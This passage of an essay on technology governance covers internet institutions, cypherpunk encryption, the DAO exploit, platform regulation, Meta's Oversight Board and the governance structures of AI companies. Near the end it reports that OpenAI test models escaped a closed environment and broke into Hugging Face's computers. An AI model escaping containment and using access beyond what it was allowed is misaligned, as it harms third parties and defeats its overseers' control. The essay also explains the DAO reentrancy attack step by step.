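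ICANN was supposed to replace one trusted engineer, Postel, with an accountable institution. One email from him had been enough to redirect most of the root servers, but his authority came from other engineers' trust, which did not protect him from the official whose government paid for his office. ICANN was at first accountable mainly to the Commerce Department, which could end their agreement on 120 days' notice. Businesses had several ways to influence ICANN's policy on names, while ordinary people who registered names had no vote in the groups that chose its policy council. The American government did not give up its contract with ICANN until October 2016.

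### The cypherpunks put their trust in mathematics

In *The Private and Open Society*, Gilmore (1991) had already called for privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws", so that no official could withdraw it. He argued that privacy laws control how people use information only after somebody has collected it, and therefore work only under a good government. A single bad government would inherit everything it needed for a police state. He preferred systems that never collected the information, so that a customer could rent a video without leaving a card number, or a driver could prove she had a licence without giving her name.

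The mathematics was public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in 1976. Each person has two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it, so strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. In 1992 Gilmore, Eric Hughes and Timothy May started a group in California to put such ideas into practice, and its members became known as cypherpunks.

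In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993), Hughes declared that "Cypherpunks write code." He argued that people must defend their own privacy with software, because governments and companies benefit from knowing about them and will not grant them privacy out of kindness. People can copy software across any border, he reasoned, and nobody can shut it down once it is widespread. The manifesto is less hostile to society than its reputation suggests, since Hughes also wrote that privacy had to be "part of a social contract" and depended on other people's cooperation. Gilmore admitted that he did not know how a society with untraceable money would enforce just laws or collect taxes, but he wanted to go ahead and look for solutions.

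Stewart Baker, until 1994 the top lawyer at the National Security Agency, mocked this outlook in a Wired article that MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) excerpts for students. He called it "romantic high-tech anarchism" and thought it odd to make wiretapping impossible instead of relying on laws to restrain it. His complaint has some merit, because encryption that blocks a dictator's wiretaps also blocks those a judge has good reason to authorize. Gilmore would reply that nobody can build a system that distinguishes between the two.

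#### PGP and the Clipper Chip

In June 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that he hurried to finish it because Senator Joe Biden had put language into a bill saying the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. Somebody posted PGP on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and it soon spread abroad. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon that required an export licence, and in 1993 the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put the program on the Internet himself.

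Prosecutors closed the Zimmermann case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. The export rules had not changed, as the civil liberties group CDT pointed out in its bulletin *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain* (1996), so other programmers might still be prosecuted. *Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996) quotes a press report in which one of the prosecutors warned people not to conclude that the Internet was "now free for export".

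Meanwhile, the government had tried to build its own rule into hardware. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper Chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies kept copies of the keys for use with legal authorisation, an arrangement known as key escrow. Each chip sent a block of data that police could use to find the right key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, noticed that the check had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try fake blocks until one passed, then use the chip's encryption without giving police access to the key. The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), answered that the technology still met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary.

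*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the final blow to the chip, which civil liberties groups, technical experts and companies already opposed. Officials then spent several more years promoting key escrow in software. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed about a dozen people from different sides, conclude that the industry's warning about lost growth abroad finally ended the policy. That is plausible, because foreign customers had little reason to buy products whose keys the US government could obtain. But Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that few of the people they approached agreed to talk, and that those who did may have been protecting their reputations.

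The law on exporting encryption also changed. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written a short program that took a type of function Americans could legally export and turned it into an encryption tool that was illegal to export. He sued the State Department with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that Gilmore had helped found. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the export rules violated the First Amendment. In September 1999 the White House dropped nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products.

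Hughes was therefore right that software would spread regardless of borders, which made the export rules look increasingly pointless. But the cypherpunks and their allies also needed a constitution, an independent judge and companies with good lobbyists. Without these, PGP's developer might have gone to prison even though the software remained in use.

### A declaration and its critics

In February 1996 Clinton signed a law that included the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded EFF with Gilmore and Mitch Kapor, responded from the World Economic Forum in Davos with a far broader claim, *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the governments of the industrial world. He argued that they lacked the consent of the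 people online and had no real means of coercing them, since identities there had no bodies. He expected order to grow out of ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good.

The second argument was already doubtful, because Zimmermann was a physical person and the servers were physical machines. The Supreme Court, itself part of the government, struck down the indecency provisions in June 1997 after civil liberties groups challenged them under the First Amendment. Barlow's point about consent was better, because an American law could affect people abroad who couldn't vote in America. But he didn't explain how people online would agree on rules, or what would happen to someone who broke them.

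Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media scholars in London, had attacked this way of thinking the year before in *The Californian Ideology*. They described it as a mixture of hippies' dislike of authority and entrepreneurs' faith in markets, united by the expectation that technology would make the state unnecessary. They objected that the state had paid for much of the technology. They also argued that the promised freedom would mostly go to people who could afford it, and pointed to Minitel, a French online service that a public telephone company had brought into millions of homes. The Defense Department financed both the early network and Postel's lists, which supports their point about funding. This public money makes it hard to present the Internet as something that grew up outside the state, though it does not by itself give a government the right to regulate what people say.

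Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, accepted that software could govern people and was worried by it. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) he listed four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. He compared two universities where he had worked. At Chicago anyone could plug a computer into the network and use it anonymously, while Harvard required people to register their machines and could trace what they did. Administrators at each university had made a choice about privacy that looked like a technical setting. Lessig used the phrase "code is law" to warn that programmers make such choices for millions of people, often without anyone else noticing. He thought the public should be able to examine and contest those choices.

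David Post, another scholar of Internet law, agreed that code embodies values but doubted that this called for more collective decisions. Users who dislike one network's rules can sometimes move to another, and he trusted that process more than politics. This works best where moving is easy, as it is between email programs. It works less well for the domain name system, which a country cannot easily leave.

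Tim Wu shifted attention to programmers' motives. *When Code Isn't Law* (2003) compares a programmer to a tax lawyer, who leaves the law as it is but finds a way for clients to pay less under it. Chemical firms in the previous decade could adopt a code of practice to make a new law less likely, whereas the programmers Wu described reduced the effect that an existing law had on them. His main example was music sharing. Copyright owners had long relied on being able to find and sue a few intermediaries, such as record companies and shops. Napster kept a central index of songs, so courts could shut it down. Later services such as Kazaa spread the index across their users' computers, so courts had no obvious target for an order. Wu thought this worked partly because many people already felt that copying music at home was harmless.

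Wu's account is a better guide to events than Barlow's, because it treats avoiding the law through code as one tactic among several, with its own drawbacks. Kazaa's users, for example, had to put up with fake files and strangers' viruses. The tactic also did not protect developers from the law permanently. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that companies could be liable for file-sharing software if they promoted it for infringement. Platform companies later used apps to test local taxi and housing laws.

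### The DAO

The most ambitious attempt to let software replace legal institutions came in 2016 on Ethereum, a network whose users' computers keep a shared ledger of a currency called ether. The ledger also stores programs called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out automatically. A German start-up, Slock.it, wrote a smart contract that worked as an investment fund and named it The DAO, for "decentralised autonomous organisation". Investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. Under the published terms, the code defined the agreement, and no explanation in ordinary language could override it.

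An investor who disliked the fund's decisions could leave and take a share of the ether into a new "child" fund. On 17 June somebody exploited the order in which the program did this:

1. The attacker asked to leave, and the program moved the attacker's share, say 100 ether, into a child fund.
2. The program then sent the attacker a small reward payment. The attacker's account was itself a program, which ran as soon as the payment arrived.
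3. That program immediately asked to leave again. The DAO had not yet reduced the attacker's balance to zero, so it moved another 100 ether.
4. The cycle repeated. After 30 rounds, a share of 100 ether would have yielded 3,000.

The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million. Programmers already knew about this type of flaw, and five days earlier a founder of Slock.it had written that it put none of The DAO's money at risk. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the ether a legitimate reward for using a feature of the contract and threatened to sue anyone who took it back. Nobody proved who wrote the letter, but its argument closely followed The DAO's published terms, and if the code was the whole agreement, it was hard to say which term the attacker had broken.

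Hardly any investors saw it that way. They believed they had joined a fund that would return each person's own share, and they interpreted the code according to that purpose, much as a court interprets a contract. The child fund's rules locked the stolen ether for about four weeks, which gave people time to argue. A group of volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining money to safety. Developers first proposed that the network refuse transactions involving The DAO, but abandoned the idea when researchers found it would expose Ethereum to a new attack.

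They turned to a "hard fork", a change to the network's rules that takes effect only for people who install new software. It would move The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract that only gave refunds. In an informal online poll that weighted votes by the amount of ether each person held, about 87% of the weighted vote favoured the fork, but the votes represented less than 6% of all the ether in existence. Most of the network installed the new software on 20 July, and the investors could get their money back.

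This was fairly close to the IETF's rough consensus and running code, but with much more money at stake and far less time. Ethereum's users had no agreed procedure for deciding when to change the ledger, because the ledger was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary, so they had to invent one within five weeks. Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can easily correct is especially relevant here, because the contract's designers had treated the difficulty of changing it as its main attraction.

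A minority refused the new software and kept using the original ledger, which became known as Ethereum Classic. Its defenders argued that a ledger is worth trusting only if nobody can rewrite it, however good the reason. If developers could reverse a theft, they said, a government or a large company might later press them to reverse a lawful payment. They also objected that the poll was rushed and that some influential supporters of the fork had money in The DAO. Supporters replied that the network was barely a year old, that The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, and that anyone who disagreed was free to keep using the old ledger.

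The Classic position is consistent, and its point about precedent is serious. But keeping the old ledger was also a collective decision, which people carried out by not installing a program. Ethereum Classic's users have since changed its software too, including the schedule for issuing new currency. They can fairly distinguish a general rule for the future from taking ether out of one account, as lawyers do when they object to retroactive laws. But making that distinction still takes human judgement, which the code could not supply.

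In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, so US securities law had applied to their sale regardless of its terms. It decided not to bring charges.

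## Platform founders: growing first and negotiating with the law later, 2004 to 2020

Unlike the DAO's designers, who hoped to do without the law, the founders of Uber and Airbnb knew they could not. Uber's app connects riders with nearby drivers, and Airbnb's website helps travellers find a place to stay in somebody's home. Most large cities already had strict rules for taxis, and many restricted short-term rentals. Both companies went into business anyway and worked to change the rules.

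*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) gave this strategy its name. The two law professors use the term for companies that enter a market intending to get its rules changed, and that treat this as "a significant part of the business plan". The paper's 2016 draft contrasts this with ordinary lobbying. American carmakers have long opposed fuel-efficiency rules, but to protect a business that was already legal. Tesla planned from the start to sell its electric cars directly to drivers, which many states prohibited to protect car dealers. Such a company doesn't always need a new statute, because a regulator's credible promise not to enforce the old one is just as useful.

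Barry and Pollman describe three tactics that these companies add to conventional lobbying. They break the law or operate in a legal grey area, and ask for forgiveness later. They try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If officials do act, the companies mobilise their customers against the officials and make the dispute as public as possible.

### Uber in New York

Uber began operating in New York in May 2011. Only taxis with a medallion, a licence the city issued in strictly limited numbers, could pick up people who hailed them on the street. Other licensed cars could carry only passengers who had booked. Uber used licensed cars, but the law was unclear about whether a request sent from the pavement two minutes before the car arrived was a booking or a hail.

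In the summer of 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a limit on the growth of large ride-hailing fleets while the city studied their effect on traffic. Uber offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall. In July it added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users the 25-minute wait that would supposedly result from the mayor's plan and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan on 22 July. That September a state judge rejected a claim by lenders to taxi medallion owners that requesting a ride by app was an illegal street hail.

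The victory over the limit lasted three years. The city had about 63,000 for-hire vehicles in 2015 and more than 100,000 by August 2018, when the council voted to stop issuing most new licences for a year and to set minimum pay for drivers. The city later extended the freeze. By 2018 the city could no longer realistically ban Uber, but it could still regulate it. The delay mattered because the freeze left the tens of thousands of cars added since 2015 on the road, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

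Barry and Pollman think such campaigns may benefit the public, because giving ordinary customers an easy way to object can counter the unequal stakes behind regulatory capture. Uber let customers object by pressing a button, but gave no similar tool to taxi drivers who were losing fares or to people stuck in traffic. Barry and Pollman also warn that these companies are "profit-seeking entities, not saints". They cite a group that spent over $20 million on a ballot measure to legalise marijuana in Ohio. The measure, which voters rejected, would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow the drug for recreational use.

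### Permissionless innovation and solutionism

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends regulatory entrepreneurs on democratic grounds, arguing that their lawbreaking offers overlooked opportunities for public feedback on the law. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues more broadly for what he calls permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. A 2017 survey of founders' politics found that many shared his distrust of regulation.

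Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, argues that trial and error lifted humanity out of poverty, hunger and early death, so slowing it does great harm, even if nobody sees the inventions that are lost. He therefore says that people who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proving that its harms are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life, and that their remedy would do more good than harm. He also points out that society can reject a technology without a law. Google withdrew its Glass spectacles from ordinary consumers within two years of their 2013 launch, partly because people found them creepy.

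The best objection to Thierer's test is that it requires evidence when evidence is hardest to get. No single Uber ride causes a traffic jam, and New York could measure the effect of 100,000 cars only once they were on its streets. Consumer disgust is also most effective as a check on a product when the people who dislike it are those who would buy it or meet its users face to face. A taxi driver who has borrowed heavily to buy a medallion cannot protect himself by refusing to use Uber. Thierer could fairly answer that New York's old limit on taxis also harmed people, including passengers in areas that yellow cabs rarely served, and that nobody made its defenders prove it was worthwhile.

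Evgeny Morozov, a technology writer, attacked the way founders defined problems. In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, he used the word "solutionism" for the habit of turning complicated social questions into neat problems that a computer can solve. One of his examples is BinCam, an experimental rubbish bin that photographed what people threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook, where households could compete at recycling. Morozov allowed that it might well improve recycling, but he argued that it could also teach people to do the right thing for points rather than out of concern for the environment. He also argued that some inefficiency and ambiguity are valuable, so an engineer who removes them may do damage without noticing.

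Morozov's objection is stronger than Weinberg's admission that technological fixes are incomplete, because Morozov doubts that the engineer has identified the right problem. Uber treated taxis as a problem of matching passengers with cars, but the city was also concerned with congestion, drivers' incomes and wheelchair access.

Thierer mentions solutionism only in passing, but he has a good answer to this kind of criticism. He complains that critics often object to a technology without proposing a remedy, or without comparing the remedy's drawbacks with those of the technology. A narrow solution may still be the best one available, and a passenger stranded late at night benefits from a car even if the city never settles what taxis are for. Morozov's argument is therefore a good reason to ask who defined a problem and what they left out, but it does not show that the product should be stopped.

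### Facebook asks for rules

Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook at Harvard in 2004. The company's best-known motto, "Move fast and break things", was mainly advice to programmers. In a 2012 letter to investors, Zuckerberg wrote that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. Two years later he replaced the motto with one that promised stable infrastructure. The original motto is weak evidence of what Zuckerberg thought about society or the law, though critics came to treat it as an admission of his attitude to both.

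By 2018 Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Failures to deal with hate speech had also contributed to real harm during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a retrospective by the Oversight Board, the panel that Facebook later created to review its decisions. In April 2018 Zuckerberg apologised at hearings in the Senate and the House of Representatives. He told senators that the real question was what the right regulation would be, not whether there should be any. Facebook had given $200,000 to a campaign against a privacy measure in California, but withdrew its support for the campaign the same week as the hearings.

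On 30 March 2019 Zuckerberg published an article in the Washington Post that called for new internet rules in four areas:

- **Harmful content.** Independent bodies would set standards for what platforms must restrict.
- **Elections.** Laws would set common standards for identifying political advertisers.
- **Privacy.** More countries would adopt rules like the European Union's data protection law.
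- **Data portability.** People could move their data from one service to another.

Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had too much power over speech and should not make so many important decisions about it alone. Leaders of AI companies made similar appeals from 2023 onward.

Much of this would have suited Facebook, which already had to obey the European privacy law and could afford large teams of moderators more easily than a small rival could. Portability is harder to explain as self-interest, since it might help users leave. The article appeared two weeks after a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook was also under a federal privacy investigation, which ended in a $5 billion penalty that July.

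### What the Oversight Board can and cannot do

Zuckerberg suggested in 2018 that Facebook might need something like a supreme court for disputed posts. The company finished the charter for its Oversight Board in September 2019. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that the company gave the Board authority to overrule him on content. The Board chose its first cases late in 2020. It now has 21 members from around the world, who judge posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads by the company's rules and international human rights standards.

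The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back if it dislikes a decision. Meta put in $130 million at the start and promised another $150 million in 2022. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a further $30 million to cover operations through 2027, but Rooprai and Singh of Reuters reported that Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. They also reported a further $13 million in May 2026, to last through 2028.

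A trust protects the Board's current budget but does not guarantee the next one. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its creation, told Platformer that this arrangement "limits their willingness to push back", since members want to keep a comfortable income (*Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*). Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, is more positive. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), she credits the Board with meaningful independence and real reforms, though the title suggests she thinks it has failed in its larger ambition to be seen as legitimate.

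Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's ruling on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so could break the law. The Board reports that Meta has kept this promise. The Board can only make recommendations on everything else, including the wording of Meta's rules, the design of its automated systems and products, the ranking of posts and the advertising business. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations. The Board also could not review account closures until a trial of such reviews began in 2026.

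The Oversight Board's best-known case showed that a binding decision can still leave the penalty to the company. In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company had set no time limit. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

#### Cases and compliance

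People sent the Board 558,235 appeals in 2024, and it issued 65 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,600 appeals. It selects cases that raise wider issues rather than trying to answer everyone, so most users who appeal get nothing from it directly. By comparison, Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under EU law, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the disputes where it could examine the content, but platforms do not have to follow its decisions.

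The Board had made 317 recommendations by August 2025. Its annual report gives the following results, which add up to 315.

| What happened to the recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
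| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The annual report's headline figure of 74% includes work in progress and work Meta says it was already doing. In its retrospective that December, the Board wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations, and Social Media Today repeated this. The Board's own table supports a figure of about a third, including partial changes.

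Some of those changes were substantial. Under its rules, Meta had removed more posts for the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", than for any other single word, often when people were reporting news. After Meta relaxed the rule at the Board's urging, the daily number of posts that used the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. After a whistleblower revealed cross-check, a programme that gave influential users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts, the Board investigated it. Meta then cut the time it took to resolve most cases in the programme's review queues by 96%.

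#### Its standing in 2026

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had significantly cut the Board's funding, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board. The $13 million announced the next month kept the Board going but left its funding after 2028 undecided. No other platform has adopted the model, although the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) now makes the case for independent oversight to AI developers.

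The Oversight Board has become more willing to criticise Meta in public. In October 2026 it complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections (Oversight Board, 2026), after Meta removed an American protest group's account and wrongly restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president. It added that Meta still published no measures of how well its election work succeeded, although the Board had requested them after Brazil's 2022 election.

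### Conviction or pressure?

Klonick thinks that in 2020, when technology companies felt vulnerable to American regulators, Zuckerberg considered Facebook's Oversight Board both right and in his own interest. If so, we can't tell from his conduct in those years how much each motive mattered, because either would have led him to do the same thing. What he did after the regulatory pressure changed is better evidence.

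In January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (The Star, 2025) noted that Meta gave no error rates. The new rules alone do not prove that he was following political power. He had defended free expression at length in a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019 and may have sincerely thought that moderation had since gone too far.

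Zuckerberg wrote in 2019 that his company should not make so many important decisions about speech alone, and he created the Board for that reason. Meta then made this change, one of its largest decisions about speech, without consulting the Board. Platformer reports that the announcement took the Board by surprise, and the Board later accused Meta of acting hastily. This is hard to reconcile with a lasting belief in outside checks, and it fits well with regulatory threat as the explanation.

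But Meta has kept funding the Oversight Board even though no American law requires it to. That suggests some commitment, though $13 million is trivial for Meta, and closing the Board would attract criticism in countries where regulators remain strict.

Comparing those countries could be another test. If Zuckerberg acts from conviction, Meta's safeguards should be similar wherever it operates, apart from what the law demands, but if he responds to pressure, they should weaken first where regulators are least threatening. Meta did drop fact-checkers in the United States before doing so elsewhere, and by September 2026 it was testing a replacement in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). But a company might introduce any new system one region at a time, so this evidence is suggestive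 at best. Private messages from before the 2018 scandals would be better evidence if they showed Zuckerberg proposing limits on his own power when nobody was asking for them.

Meta's public explanations are unlikely to settle the matter. In *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (August 2026), Meta announced an agreement with a group of state attorneys general on protecting teenagers. It presented the agreement as part of its "longstanding efforts" to support teenagers and urged its competitors to join.

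## AI founders write rules for their own companies, 2010 to 2026

The founders of several leading AI companies tried to restrain themselves much earlier in their companies' lives than Facebook, which was 15 years old when it finished the charter for its Oversight Board. Some did so before they had anything to sell. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and they doubted that a company run for its shareholders would handle it safely.

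### DeepMind's conditions of sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They sold it to Google in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, on condition that Google set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The Economist's magazine 1843 later reported that a further agreement gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

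Google never announced who sat on the board or what it decided. In 2015 an oversight council that included Elon Musk met at his rocket company, SpaceX. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. He co-founded OpenAI a few months later.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology, and that Google had ended the talks. Google had paid for DeepMind's computers and covered its heavy losses. The founders could insist on conditions in 2014 because they could still refuse to sell, but after the sale they had little to bargain with except the threat of resigning.

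### Principles at Asilomar and Google

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, invited AI researchers and founders to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The attendees produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Hassabis, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, signed the principles. The signatories agreed that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

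The biologists' statement had specified precautions for particular experiments, including some that an inspector could check, such as an air lock. A government agency adopted it the next day. The AI principles did not define what counted as cutting corners, and no agency adopted them, so they are better evidence of what leading developers would say in public than of any limit on their work.

Google wrote more specific rules in 2018, after employees objected to its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI Principles that ruled out four kinds of use, including in weapons and in surveillance that violated international norms.

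In February 2025 Google deleted that list. Hassabis, by then head of Google's combined AI laboratories, and James Manyika, another executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law. Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that Google keep it out of military work, and he may well have changed his mind in good faith since then. But only the employees who objected in 2018 had made Google face consequences for ignoring them, and the company could rewrite the principles once it no longer feared their protests.

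### OpenAI's nonprofit and its Charter

Musk, Sutskever, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so no investor could remove OpenAI's board, which had the power to dismiss the chief executive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their legal duties to its charitable purpose, and that usually only other directors or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

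OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 makes an unusually demanding promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival deserved its help. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that fought OpenAI's later restructuring, found the clause still on the company's website in September 2026 but little sign of how OpenAI would carry it out. Altman had recently said he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and on that timeline the clause should already be affecting OpenAI's plans.

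The Charter also predicted that safety concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the others for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already built their own copy of the full model in August. Szilard had faced the same difficulty in 1939, since holding back a result gains little time if others can reproduce it. Some researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract attention, though the delay did give the company nine months to watch how people used the smaller versions.

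Training larger models cost more than donors would give, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could sell shares. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary. The first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss doubts that such caps change investors' behaviour. A large technology company may invest mainly to get early access to new models or to sell computing power, and a cap on dividends limits neither benefit. An investor near the cap also has less reason to give up revenue now for a bigger payoff later, which costly safety work may require. These are good objections to the cap as a curb on greed. But the cap was also meant to share out the money if AGI made OpenAI extremely rich, and to do that it only had to still be in place when that happened.

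### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision just before the public did. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. By the following Wednesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board.

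Every formal power worked as the founders had designed it. The directors used their right to dismiss Altman, and nobody with a vote overruled them. They gave way because they were about to be left in charge of a company with no staff. The employees were loyal to Altman, but many also owned shares and were about to sell some in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so it is hard to separate their loyalty from their financial interest.

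Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter studied the episode. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that they conclude the directors harmed their own cause, because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading safety researchers left. They found the same pattern at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, and after boycotts and lawsuits Unilever gave the partner permanent rights.

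The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was also a poor test of whether such a board can put safety before profit. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over product safety. The directors had not prepared the staff or Microsoft for the decision. A board that published a detailed account of a dangerous decision might keep more of its employees, but nobody has tried this.

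### What the 2025 restructuring left in place

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would keep a large stake in the company but lose control of it. Former employees, Nobel laureates and others asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states. The revised plan, completed in October, removed the caps on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about a quarter of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

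The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Control now works as follows:

1. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
2. Those directors oversee the chief executive and can dismiss him.
3. On safety and security they may consider only OpenAI's mission. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), they may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
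4. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
5. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, and the Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing.

On paper the third rule is stricter than anything in ordinary company law, but the choice of directors weakens it. Until 2026 every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so most of them were supervising themselves. The agreement required a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not named one, and that its two newest directors, who sat on both boards, ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed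 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of its rival Anthropic. He joined the safety committee and will be only an observer on the company's board.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's structure affects what it does. But Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and a company can easily agree to a short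 delay.

A harder case came two months later, in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had taken a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs, and found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. The campaign is a critic of OpenAI, and some of its doubts rest on what the company has not said. Even so, the committee's directors work part-time and can halt an activity only if someone tells them about it.

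### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

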